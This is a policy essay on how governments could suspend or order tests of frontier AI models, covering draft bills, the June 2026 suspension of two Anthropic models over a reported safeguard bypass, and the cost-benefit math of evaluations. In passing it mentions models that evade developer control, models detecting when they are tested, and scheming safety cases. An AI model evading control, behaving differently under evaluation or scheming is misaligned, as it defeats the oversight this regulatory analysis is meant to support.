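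Section 8 limits the damage a mistaken order can do. An order can be limited to certain users, uses or channels of access, or to the time when a named safeguard is missing. It must state the criteria for lifting it and describe any fix that would end the risk. The developer can apply to have it lifted and must get an answer within 14 days. These limits matter because a developer that defies an order faces a penalty of up to $10 million a day.

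### Anthropic's draft bill: convince a judge first

On October 16, 2026, Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing congressional offices a draft bill, the AEGIS Act. Under the draft, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend a model, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, and no other federal agency could suspend one at all. The department would need to establish that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people.

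Mother Jones' *Anthropic's AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objects that, under the bill, the government could not block a model that seemed likely to kill only a few people, or one that enabled fraud. The first objection also applies to the FRONTIER Act, which uses the same figures. But that act covers more kinds of danger, including chemical and nuclear weapons and serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight.

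The more important difference is the burden of proof in court. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate quoted in thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, says the department would have to explain in detail why no alternative would prevent the catastrophe, and the judge would not defer to its view. He says the draft also requires the judge to consider the harm a restriction would do to the developer and others, but lists no considerations in favor of a restriction.

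If Calvin reads Anthropic's draft bill correctly, the government would have to prove both that a model poses a risk and that the developer could not fix the problem some other way. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, the Secretary can issue an emergency order whether or not the developer could fix it another way. Calvin concludes that Anthropic's bill would probably make it harder than it is now to get a court order against a dangerous model, partly because it would also stop states from suspending models to prevent imminent catastrophes.

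Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, is less hostile, calling the draft "pretty reasonable", though weaker than the FRONTIER Act on emergency powers and rulemaking. He also gives the best argument for the weaker emergency power, that a president who disliked a particular AI company could easily abuse a stronger one. But he criticises the draft for not requiring the government to license evaluators. Without licensing, he argues, they would compete to offer developers the cheapest and least troublesome reviews.

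This gap in licensing makes the high burden of proof harder to defend. Evaluators would have to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours, but developers would choose and pay the evaluators. thezvi points out that the evaluator would probably be the government's only source of information from inside the company. The department would therefore have to persuade a judge with evidence that came largely from a firm its opponent had hired. A high burden of proof is easier to justify when the party that carries it can do its own investigation.

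### Anthropic's defence and what it promised to change

thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes a reply to the critics from Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team. He said the aim was to let the department ask a court to block a model that has dangerous capabilities and insufficient safeguards, with an independent evaluator's assessment as support. He compared this to how the government handles urgent chemical and workplace risks. In his view, the power to halt a model is substantial and needs protection against abuse, but he accepted that the standard must not be so strict that officials could not use the power when they had to.

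thezvi rejects the comparison because a workplace hazard does ordinary amounts of harm, while a mistake with frontier AI might be irreversible. He wants the government to take the model down first and argue about it later. He also notes that in workplace safety cases the government can get a temporary restraining order without giving notice, so even Cimino's own comparison allows fast action. A judge-first system could work if the law guaranteed a ruling within hours and set a low standard for a short order. The burden Calvin describes would make that unlikely.

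Cimino defended the harm threshold on the grounds that it came from California law and left other government powers and companies' liability intact. But in that law, the threshold determines what developers must report and plan for, so the same figure may not suit a decision about stopping a model.

thezvi argues that an event like the Hugging Face breach would not meet the threshold, since it killed nobody and did less than $1 billion of damage. That isn't quite right, because the test concerns the risk of harm and not the harm done. The department could argue that an escaped model might have caused a disaster. But it would have to persuade a judge of this when the actual damage was small. Cimino also said that the draft requires developers to report any model that breaks containment and gains access to outside systems, and lets a court halt a dangerous model's internal use. thezvi considers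 the second provision a big improvement on earlier proposals.

Anthropic's firmest promise was to rewrite the draft's wording on overriding state laws. Cimino admitted on October 18 that this wording was "not precise enough", according to *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики* (2026), a Russian news report. He also said it was probably time to re-evaluate the harm threshold, and that Anthropic was working on rules against choosing lenient evaluators. On the burden of proof, he offered only to continue the dialogue.

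The same report quotes David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, who criticized the draft from the other direction, warning that its lower threshold for covering developers could include much of Silicon Valley and hurt start-ups. In early November the bill was still an early, private draft and one of several competing proposals, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

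### Acting only on listed violations

The June 2026 framework on which Anthropic based the draft takes a different approach to proof. Under its "cabined discretion" option, an agency could act only on listed violations. Three of these are procedural, such as a missing evaluation, and the agency could prove them without any evidence that the model was dangerous.

The fourth violation is a finding by the developer or its evaluator that a model, as deployed, poses a "significant risk of catastrophic harm". This is a lower standard than the draft bill's imminent risk. The agency would only have to show that the developer or evaluator had made the finding, not defend it as its own.

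Anthropic lists fines and a ban on releasing further models among the possible remedies. In extreme cases, the agency could also restrict models already in use. Another option would require the agency to sue for any of these remedies, though the law could allow provisional ones in an emergency. A provisional remedy would end after a set period unless a court upheld it.

This approach deals well with a developer that refuses to test. The missing test is itself a violation, so the agency can block the next release without proving what the test would have found. The rule resembles REACH's "no data, no market". The approach works badly when a developer has done everything required and the evaluator has missed something, because officials then have no violation to cite.

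The framework also envisages that a government agency could eventually evaluate models itself. The limit on officials acting on their own view of a risk would then mean much less, because the government's own finding could count as the violation.

### The June 2026 suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department restricted two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, under a power that Congress had not designed for AI safety. Fable 5 was the company's new public model, built on Mythos 5, a more capable cybersecurity model. The department sent a letter ordering Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably sort users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone within hours (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

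The two sides disagreed about what had led to the order. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, had shown officials a way round Fable's safeguards. He said the technique could make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused the government's request to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic said that a tester had found a narrow flaw that exposed only a few minor vulnerabilities. It said the government already knew of these, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had the same problem.

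Amazon has invested in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, so if it was the source, it had little obvious reason to invent a flaw. That makes it more likely that the flaw existed but is little evidence of how serious it was. A test could have settled much of the dispute by checking what the flaw let a user do and whether other public models allowed the same. If they did, the danger might still have been real, but there would have been no good reason to restrict only Anthropic's models.

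Few people saw the evidence, which the outside company showed to the administration. The letter to Anthropic gave no specific details of the national security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic evidently knew roughly what the complaint was, since it described its understanding that same day, but it is unclear how much of the underlying demonstration officials had shared with it. The government did not publish the order, its reasons or its legal basis at the time, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls” Directive* (2026) noted.

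### The legal basis

The department used an "is-informed" letter, which notifies a company that it needs a licence for certain exports. These letters take effect without public rulemaking, and officials had regularly sent them to block sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for the June letter. One was a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a rule that lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence.

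Both grounds were open to challenge. The department had never treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology, according to Mayer Brown. Three of its advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, had led companies to believe that remote use of software was not an export. The House had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought the existing law was insufficient. The rule on military intelligence concerns particular countries, such as China and Russia, but the letter covered every foreign person.

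Rozenshtein, a law professor, was more sympathetic and called the legal theory plausible. He thought the case was strongest for the model's weights, followed by dangerous outputs such as material for cyberattacks. A ban on all foreign use would be justified only if Anthropic's safeguards were inadequate, which was in dispute. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing in part that it exceeded the department's authority.

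### How the order ended

On June 26, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Roughly 100 vetted American institutions regained access, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *How Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (2026). Fable 5 remained unavailable.

The department withdrew all the controls on June 30, 18 days after the letter, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Lutnick cited his officials' evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the two models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. DW reports that Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks proactively and to cooperate with the government. Lutnick said publicly that the two sides had spent the time ensuring Fable's "alignment"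 with American interests (quoted in Bove, 2026).

### Acting without a stated trigger, standard or hearing

Export control law did set a partial standard, since the department had to find an unacceptable risk of diversion. But that standard concerns who might obtain an item, and does not specify how dangerous a model must be or how badly its safeguards must fail before the government may act. Another developer with a similar flaw could not have told from the June order whether it would be restricted too.

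Anthropic also bore the burden of proof in practice. The models stayed offline until officials were satisfied, and the company had to negotiate without a hearing at which the government had to present its evidence. Because the order ended in an agreement, it set no precedent for how much evidence is enough.

The government published no reasons for the order, which made it harder for outsiders to judge whether it was responding to the flaw or acting out of hostility to Anthropic. The company was already fighting the Pentagon in court over its designation as a supply-chain risk, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth welcomed the export order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop Anthropic. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable models from other developers. None of this proves hostility, and if the flaw was as serious as Sacks said, officials had good reason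 to hurry.

The main advantage of the June order was speed. The models went offline within hours, whereas under Anthropic's draft bill they would have stayed in use until a judge was convinced. The FRONTIER Act would have allowed the same speed if the Secretary had determined that the flaw created an imminent catastrophic risk. Anthropic's argument about rival models might not have helped it much, because the bill excludes information that people can get elsewhere only if it is available "from a source other than a foundation model".

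Section 8 would have given Anthropic a statement of the preliminary basis for the order and the criteria for lifting it. Anthropic might not have received a hearing decision within 18 days, since the Secretary has 30 days to reach one. The entire suspension would have fitted within a single provisional order, which courts could review only on constitutional grounds. In that respect, the FRONTIER Act would have given Anthropic's customer less protection than existing law did, since existing law allowed the customer to sue.

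Section 8 also probably would not prevent another order like this one. The bill makes it the only way for the government to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk, but officials could still use export controls by saying they were worried about diversion to foreign intelligence services. A developer would then have to show that catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the officials' real reason. Cimino said Anthropic's draft would also leave export controls in place.

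### Restricting a model while someone tests it

A temporary restriction during testing could link the two burdens of proof while keeping them separate. Officials would show grounds for concern, order a test, and limit the model's use until the result arrived or a deadline passed. To keep the limits in place after that, they would have to meet the higher standard for a lasting restriction.

American law already treats new chemicals in roughly this way, and a clinical hold on a drug trial works similarly. But restricting a released model disrupts people who already rely on it, while new chemicals and trial drugs have no established customers. Grounds for concern alone should therefore not be enough to restrict a released model. Otherwise, officials could order a suspension as easily as a test. A law could also require them to show that the suspected harm would be grave and could plausibly happen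 before the test was finished.

The FRONTIER Act contains most of the powers needed to restrict a model while it is tested. The Secretary could issue a provisional order while the Under Secretary required an ad hoc assessment under section 5(h), and the order could make a satisfactory result one of the criteria for lifting it. However, the bill does not require anyone to order a test during the 45 days, and section 5(h) covers only the largest developers. The Secretary would also need to determine that the risk was imminent and catastrophic, which may be too demanding when the purpose of the test is to find out whether it is.

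Forty-five days should be long enough for many tests of AI models. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed less than a day to complete AISI's Zero Energy range, whereas dosing alone took about three months in the antimony study in rats. Arranging access and agreeing on what the results mean would take longer than running the tests. If officials cause the delay, the restriction should lapse at the deadline, but a developer that withholds access should not be able to end the restriction by waiting.

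The test would need to answer a narrow question, such as whether a reported way round the model's safeguards still works. A developer that had to prove its model safe in general might never get the restriction lifted, because failing to find a dangerous ability is weak evidence that the model lacks it. It could more easily show that the reported method no longer works, and in a case like the June one, that might have been enough to restore most access while testers examined the remaining risks.

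The restriction could also be narrow. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, argues that regulators should first let a developer repair its safeguards and verify the repair, and escalate only if that fails. Even then, it prefers extra safeguards against the specific dangerous behaviour, or access only for vetted users, to a complete shutdown. It cites the limited return of Mythos 5 as proof that narrower options existed in June. Extra safeguards are less reassuring when the existing ones may have failed, so limiting who can use the model is probably the better temporary measure.

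Neither measure would have much effect once a developer has published a model's weights, because nobody can recall the copies. A test of such a model could prevent harm only if it came before release.

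## How much evidence should be needed before a test is ordered

The laws and bills described so far set the standard of proof for a test order with phrases such as "may present" and "reason to suspect". Officials and judges still have to decide how likely danger must be to meet that standard. The threshold should depend on how much of a burden an unnecessary test would be and how much harm an untested product could do.

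*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer and colleagues, describes an "evidence dilemma" in AI policy. Because AI changes so quickly, governments risk entrenching ineffective rules if they act early and leaving society exposed to serious harm if they wait. A test order is a middle course because it produces evidence while the product stays in use, but testing has costs and the result may be wrong.

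### When a test is worth its cost

Value-of-information analysis is a method for deciding whether to collect more evidence before acting. Under this method, a test is useful only if its result could change the decision. Suppose an authority can either leave a product on the market, or order a test and restrict the product if the test finds a danger. Let p be the chance that the product is dangerous. The table defines the other quantities and gives illustrative values, with costs in millions of dollars.

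| Quantity | Symbol | Chemical | AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm from a dangerous product left unrestricted | H | 500 | 10,000 |
| Cost of restricting a dangerous product | M | 100 | 1,000 |
| Cost of wrongly restricting a safe product | R | 50 | 500 |
| Cost of the test, including delay | C | 2 | 20 |
| Share of dangerous products the test catches | s | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Share of safe products that set off a false alarm | f | 0.1 | 0.1 |

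Hagiwara, Paoli and colleagues (2022) valued each life saved at $8.8 million in *A value of information framework for assessing the trade-offs associated with uncertainty*. At that rate, $500 million of harm is equivalent to about 57 deaths, and $10 billion to about 1,100.

If the authority does nothing, the expected cost is pH, the chance of danger multiplied by the harm.

If it orders a test, it pays C whatever the result. When the product is dangerous, the test catches it with probability s, and the restriction costs M. Otherwise the product stays in use and causes harm H. When the product is safe, the test raises a false alarm with probability f, and society loses R. The expected cost of testing is therefore:

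C + p[sM + (1 − s)H] + (1 − p)fR

The test is worth ordering if this is less than pH, which simplifies to:

ps(H − M) > C + (1 − p)fR

The left side is the harm that the authority can expect the test to prevent, after subtracting the cost of the restriction. The right side is the cost of the test plus the expected cost of a false alarm. Solving for p gives the minimum chance of danger that justifies a test:

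p > (C + fR) / (s(H − M) + fR)

For the chemical, this is 7 divided by 325, or about 2%. For the AI model, it is 70 divided by 5,450, or about 1.3%. In both examples, the authority should order a test even if the product is very probably safe.

These figures support a low standard of proof for test orders. In the chemical example, the "more likely than not" standard that the chemical industry proposed in 1988 would be more than 20 times too high. The "more-than-theoretical" standard that the court accepted instead is much closer to the formula's threshold. The formula also supports the EPA's "see-saw" approach, because the threshold falls as the possible harm grows.

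If the probability that an average untested product is dangerous already exceeds the threshold for ordering a test, the authority has no reason to wait for grounds for concern about a particular product. It should test all of them if its budget allows.

In both examples, false alarms raise the threshold more than the price of the test does. If the AI test were free, the threshold would fall only from 1.3% to 0.9%, because the authority would still sometimes restrict a safe model by mistake. It can make fewer of these mistakes by checking a worrying result before it restricts anything, although a second test may wrongly clear a few dangerous products. This is another reason to keep the burden of proof for a restriction separate from the burden for a test.

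### What happens when the test is weak

If the AI test catches only one dangerous model in ten (s = 0.1), the threshold rises from 1.3% to about 7%. Officials need stronger evidence before they order a test because the test is less likely to give them useful information.

This does not mean the model is safer, because the chance of danger and the possible harm are the same as before and only the quality of the test has changed. If an authority with poor tests orders few of them, that does not show that few models are dangerous.

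A low value of s is realistic for AI because tests run on small budgets can miss a lot. AI systems also typically detect when someone is testing them, according to the *February 2026 progress report* (2026) from METR, a research group that evaluates AI models. The better response to a weak test is usually to improve it. In this example, raising s from 0.1 to 0.6 would be worthwhile even if it made the test five times as expensive, because the threshold would still fall from about 7% to 2.8%.

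### If untested products stay off the market

The calculation changes if the product stays off the market until it passes a test, as a new medicine does. Doing nothing now costs pM + (1 − p)R, because the restriction applies whether or not the product is dangerous. The expected cost of testing is the same as before, provided that the authority releases any product that passes. Testing is worthwhile when:

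(1 − p)(1 − f)R > C + p(1 − s)(H − M)

The left side is the benefit of letting safe products onto the market. The right side is the cost of the test plus the expected harm from dangerous products that pass it. Solving for p now gives a maximum:

p < ((1 − f)R − C) / ((1 − f)R + (1 − s)(H − M))

For the AI model, this is 430 divided by 4,050, or about 11%. For the chemical, it is about 34%, mainly because the test misses fewer dangerous products and each miss does less harm.

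When p is above the maximum, a pass is not reassuring enough to justify release. Suppose officials think there is a 20% chance that an AI model is dangerous. If the model passes, the chance falls only to 10%, because the test misses four in ten dangerous models. Releasing the model would then cause an expected $900 million of additional harm, compared with $450 million in expected losses from keeping a safe model off the market. Officials should keep the model off the market whether it passes or fails, so the test would not change their decision.

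The developer could still get the model onto the market by making it less dangerous, for instance with better safeguards, or by finding a better test. With a test that caught 95% of dangerous models, the maximum would rise from 11% to about 48%. An approval system for products that are probably dangerous therefore needs demanding tests.

Testing is the best option when the chance of danger falls between the two thresholds. Below the lower one, it is better to leave the product alone, and above the upper one, it is better to restrict it without a test. In the AI example, the thresholds are 1.3% and 11%. If the test catches only one dangerous model in ten, testing is never the best option, and officials would do better to leave the model alone when the chance of danger is below about 5% and restrict it when the chance is higher.

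The calculation leaves out some good reasons to demand more evidence for a restriction, such as the danger that officials will abuse the power. But it shows that when the only available test is poor, requiring it can be the wrong response to a serious suspicion.

### What chemical tests cost, and how long they take

Real test orders suggest that $2 million is a reasonable figure for the chemical example. EPA's *Planned Test Orders FY23* (2024) estimated that 15 tests of one PFAS, NMeFOSE, would cost about $1.34 million. Measuring the chemical's acidity would cost under $1,000, and studying how an animal's body absorbs, processes and gets rid of it about $573,000. The total may be too high, because whether the company has to do some of the later tests depends on the results of the cheaper ones.

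Ordering tests on a whole family of chemicals can be expensive. EPA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Proposed New Collection and Request for Comment* (2024) put laboratory costs for PFAS test orders at about $129 million a year, spread across 13 companies.

The tests are also slow. EPA's March 2024 order for a PFAS gave companies 12 months to produce just the first tier of results. A standard study of cancer and long-term toxicity involves 480 animals and 104 weeks of dosing, according to *An Integrated Experimental Design for the Assessment of Multiple Toxicological End Points*. *Historical perspective of the cancer bioassay* (2005) estimated that a rodent cancer study takes three to six years and costs $1 million to $3 million, including preparation and analysis.

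Hagiwara and colleagues studied how much this delay matters. They compared two hypothetical tests of a chemical that everyone in the United States is exposed to. One test cost $5,000 and took a year. The other cost $5 million and took five years, but estimated the chemical's toxicity much more precisely. In their main example, the regulator weighed the health benefits of reducing exposure against the cost over 20 years.

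If the results were available immediately, the slow test would be worth slightly more than the quick one, at $11.3 billion against $9.8 billion. After the researchers allowed for the delay, the quick test was worth about $7 billion, and the slow test was about $2.3 billion worse than no test. A regulator that waited five years for the better answer would leave people exposed when it could have acted on what it already knew.

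The result depends on whether the regulator can act without a test. Hagiwara and colleagues also considered a regulator that does nothing until it is confident that the risk exceeds a fixed level. For that regulator, even a slow test was better than none, because without one it would not have protected anyone. This regulator more closely resembles an authority that carries the burden of proof for a product already on sale.

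Another study of toxicity testing, *A Framework that Considers the Impacts of Time, Cost, and Uncertainty*, also found speed valuable. Cutting a test's cost to a fifth made it five times as cost-effective, because an agency could test five times as many chemicals. Cutting its duration to a fifth increased cost-effectiveness many times more than that when the regulator cared about the near future.

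An expensive test is not necessarily accurate either. In *Information value of the rodent bioassay* (1988), Lave, Ennever and Rosenkranz compared the costs and benefits of long-term cancer tests in rats and mice. They concluded that these tests were rarely the best way to classify a chemical and that short laboratory tests would be better for most, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Rat Studies’ Value Doubted*. In one testing programme, 30% of the chemicals behaved differently in rats and mice, so neither animal is likely to be a very reliable guide to effects in people.

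### What AI evaluations cost, and how long they take

Running an AI model through a test can be very cheap, as GPT-6.2 Astra's $168 runs on Zero Energy showed. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that one run through GAIA, a test of general assistant tasks, can cost up to $2,829, and that a benchmark that asks a model to replicate 20 research papers costs about $9,500.

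Reliable results cost more because a model's performance varies, so testers have to repeat the runs. On one benchmark, success fell from 60% in a single run to 25% when success had to be consistent across eight runs. A project that tested nine models on nine benchmarks spent about $40,000, and running everything eight times would have cost about $320,000. For dangerous capabilities, a single success may be enough to worry officials, since an attacker can also keep trying. Repeated runs are then useful mainly for finding abilities that a model shows only occasionally.

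Independent assessments of developers are more expensive. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) gives loose estimates for different levels of assurance:

- A basic review lasting from several weeks to a few months might cost $300,000 to $600,000. It could find obvious dangers but would miss capabilities that are difficult to draw out.
- A review over several months, in which the auditors rely mainly on evidence they have checked themselves, might cost $1 million or more.
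- Continuous access and specialised verification could cost several million dollars a year. The paper considers the first version of this very difficult today, and the most rigorous version infeasible.

All of these are far below the $20 million in the AI example. If the test cost $1 million, the threshold would be 0.9% instead of 1.3%. The $20 million allows for delay and the developer's staff time, which are harder to estimate.

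Tests of whether AI helps people do something dangerous take the longest, because researchers have to recruit people and watch them work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. About half of them, chosen at random, could use AI models as well as the internet.

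Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. But those with AI generally got further through the intermediate steps, and grew cells successfully about six days sooner. The researchers' best estimate was that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. So few people in either group finished that the trial could easily have missed a modest effect.

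*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a computer-based study, reported a much more alarming result. It tested novices on eight sets of biology problems relevant to biosecurity, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet.

The studies don't contradict each other, since knowing how to do an experiment is different from doing it well by hand. If officials are worried about a novice growing a virus, the laboratory trial is the more direct test, and the computer-based one might give a false alarm. If they are worried about someone who has laboratory skills but lacks knowledge, the computer-based study may be more relevant, though its participants were novices too. A test's values of s and f therefore depend on the harm officials suspect.

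### How much time testers get

Developers have good reason to give testers as little time as possible before a release. The EU's Code of Practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found that testers often get much less. Outside evaluators had a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. With three weeks or less, testers usually cannot design new tests, adapt existing ones or repeat those that failed.

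Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), a law firm briefing, advises developers to consider allowing time in their release schedules for the voluntary American review, which can take up to 30 days. Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* (2026) says the review could delay a public release by more than 30 days, because it comes before the developer shares the model with trusted partners, who usually get it before the public.

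When a product is valuable, delay can be the largest cost of testing it. An extra year of sales under patent could be worth a billion dollars to the manufacturer of a best-selling medicine, according to *Science, politics, and health in the brave new world*. For a frontier model that earned as much, a 30-day delay would cost about $80 million. If the total cost of the test rose to $100 million, the threshold in the AI example would still be only 2.8% for a model that stays on the market by default. The maximum for a model that stays off the market would fall from about 11% to 9%.

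An authority should therefore worry more about a test too short to find anything than about a few weeks' delay. This conclusion assumes the possible harm is as large as in the example, and it would be weaker for a model that could do only modest damage.

### Testing again when the product changes

A chemical study can stay useful for decades, as the 1954 study of antimony workers did, but *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that an AI assessment can become stale within days or weeks. Charnock and colleagues point out that a model may change significantly even during a 20-day evaluation, so testers may examine a different version from the one people eventually use.

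Replacing a model early weakens the case for an expensive one-off test. Suppose the AI figures in the table cover five years of use, but the developer replaces the model after six months. If the harm and the costs of restriction are spread evenly over time, H, M and R all shrink to a tenth, while the test still costs $20 million. The threshold rises from 1.3% to 4.6%. If researchers can reuse their methods and existing access to test the next version for only $2 million, the threshold for that version is again 1.3%.

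A test order for an AI model should cover later versions too, unlike an order for a chemical, which can usually end with the final report. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests matching how often something is checked to how quickly it changes. Auditors would review a company's governance once or twice a year, examine its decisions after events such as releases and incidents, and use automated monitoring for behaviour that changes constantly. Approval would lapse or drop to a lower level when a material change undermined the assumptions behind it. The paper acknowledges that experts do not yet agree on how large a change in a model's capabilities should require a new assessment.

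### Estimating an unfamiliar harm

Toxicologists can use results from tested chemicals to estimate roughly how likely an untested one is to be dangerous. Hagiwara and colleagues assumed that the toxicity of a little-studied chemical could lie anywhere within a ten-million-fold range, but they could base that range on data. There is no comparable record of past disasters for the most serious AI risks, so any value for p or H relies much more on judgement.

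The threshold depends heavily on that judgement. In the AI example, it is about 11% if H is $2 billion and about 0.1% if H is $100 billion. Someone can therefore justify fewer or more tests by choosing a lower or higher H, so it would be a mistake to write a percentage into law on this basis.

The formula is more useful for deciding what officials should have to explain when they order a test. They should identify the harm they suspect, give evidence that it is plausible for this model, and explain how the test could detect it. ECHA must do something similar for a substance evaluation. Modest evidence should be enough when the harm would be very severe, but an official who cannot describe a plausible way for the harm to happen has no basis for choosing a test.

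Passing a test also does not rule out harms that the test was not designed to find. A standard animal study looks for known types of damage, such as tumours or birth defects, and can miss others. AI evaluations have the same limit, but the range of things a general-purpose model might do is much wider. A model that passes tests for cyberattacks and biological weapons may still be dangerous in a way that nobody thought to test.

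### Few developers, fast releases

The EPA has to choose among tens of thousands of chemicals, so a cheap test used on many of them may do more good than a thorough test of a few. AI authorities have far fewer frontier models to examine. By May 2026, five developers had agreed to give CAISI access to models before release, and CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. An authority with enough staff could examine every leading model in some depth, at least while there are few developers.

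The harder problem is starting tests quickly enough. An EPA order gives a company 45 days just to state how it will comply, and the company must then submit a plan for each study. On that schedule, a 30-day review of an AI model would end before testing began. An AI authority should therefore agree on access and build its tests in advance, so that it can start testing within days of finding grounds for concern.

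## Arguments over who should carry the burden

Writers on AI policy disagree about who should have to meet the standard of proof for test orders, even if that standard is low. Some want developers to prove that a model is safe before release, and others want governments to wait for evidence of danger before they impose costs. A compromise would require basic data from every frontier developer and let an authority order more tests on modest grounds. All of these views draw on older safety laws, including chemicals law.

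### An early comparison with hazardous substances

In a February 2020 blog post, *Can the regulation of hazardous substances help us think about regulation of AI?*, Dodds imagined AI rules modelled on REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, as a thought experiment about "no data, no market". Companies that built well-defined applications, such as facial recognition or self-driving cars, would register them, test them under agreed protocols and document their safety. They would share data and split the cost of testing, as chemical companies do in Europe.

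Registration has carried over to frontier AI better than data sharing has. Two chemical companies that sell the same molecule can share a rat study, but rival AI developers sell different models, so a test of one is only weak evidence about another. Developers could share test materials instead, but *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) warns that someone could use a dataset for testing dangerous abilities to train a model to have them. Sharing results is also risky, because a developer that learns it has fallen behind may neglect safety to catch up. An authority could reduce both risks by keeping the test materials itself and publishing only whether a model had crossed a set threshold.

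### Developers should show safety before release

*Certified Safe* (2024) sets out a detailed approval system for frontier AI. It begins with the 1937 poisoning that led Congress to require evidence that medicines were safe. The manufacturer had checked the medicine's flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not whether it was toxic. Similarly, American AI developers in 2024 ran only the tests they chose.

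The plan draws on how the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft. A developer would need a regulator's permission to start any training run above a large compute threshold. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for release, and the developer would plan experiments to show that the model met each one. If the model met them all, the regulator would allow its release under stated conditions.

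The best argument for approval is that a company has most reason to produce evidence while it is waiting to sell. *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Carpenter, 2024) cites a study of medicines that the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, the companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further studies. Carpenter adds that drug companies make more profit from their newest products than from older ones, so they have good reason to satisfy the agency that will judge their next application.

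Requiring approval can also produce knowledge that the market would not. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) argues that people knew little about how medicines worked until the FDA gave companies a reason to find out. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which interviewed 20 experts, concluded that general-purpose models are at least as complex as the riskiest class of medical devices, and more novel.

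A developer could submit a safety case instead of having to prove that its model could never do harm. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a particular context. The argument might be that the model lacks a dangerous ability, or that the developer's controls would stop the model from using one.

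The main objection is that approval may not suit AI. According to Carpenter, the approval of medicines depends on several conditions:

- The regulator can identify the product and the company responsible for it.
- It can see that companies are developing products and running experiments, and it can see the results.
- It knows most of the things that can go wrong and can estimate how often they do.
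- The industry is concentrated enough for the regulator to watch.

AI meets some of these conditions poorly. Developers keep changing their models, and other people can make modified copies. The condition about known harms is probably the hardest to meet. Researchers can count cases of liver damage among patients in a trial, but there is no comparable record of the gravest AI harms.

The AI Now Institute also doubts that anyone can list in advance the possible harms of a general-purpose model, and thinks FDA-style methods best fit the finished applications built on one. It warns against copying how the FDA is funded. Companies pay fees for the agency's reviews, and the agency must regularly account to them for its budget, which may give them influence over it.

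Carpenter does not rule out approval. High costs may keep the number of developers small, and large training runs use computing power and energy that a regulator might detect. The FDA often approves cancer drugs because they shrink tumours, without waiting to see whether patients live longer, and jailbreak test results might serve as a similar early sign for AI. Carpenter also proposes "speculative pathology", in which people and AI systems describe harms that have not yet happened so that regulators know what to look for. *Certified Safe* proposes replacing the question of whether a model is safe with a list of specific requirements, though it says that writing the list and designing reliable experiments are among the main challenges.

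Experience with safety cases suggests that those challenges are serious. Google DeepMind wrote one claiming that scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developer did not intend, could not cause severe harm in any of the company's internal uses. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) points out that customers receive the model but not the company's internal controls, so they would have to build their own safety case. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) recommends that safety cases state which changes to the model or its use would invalidate them.

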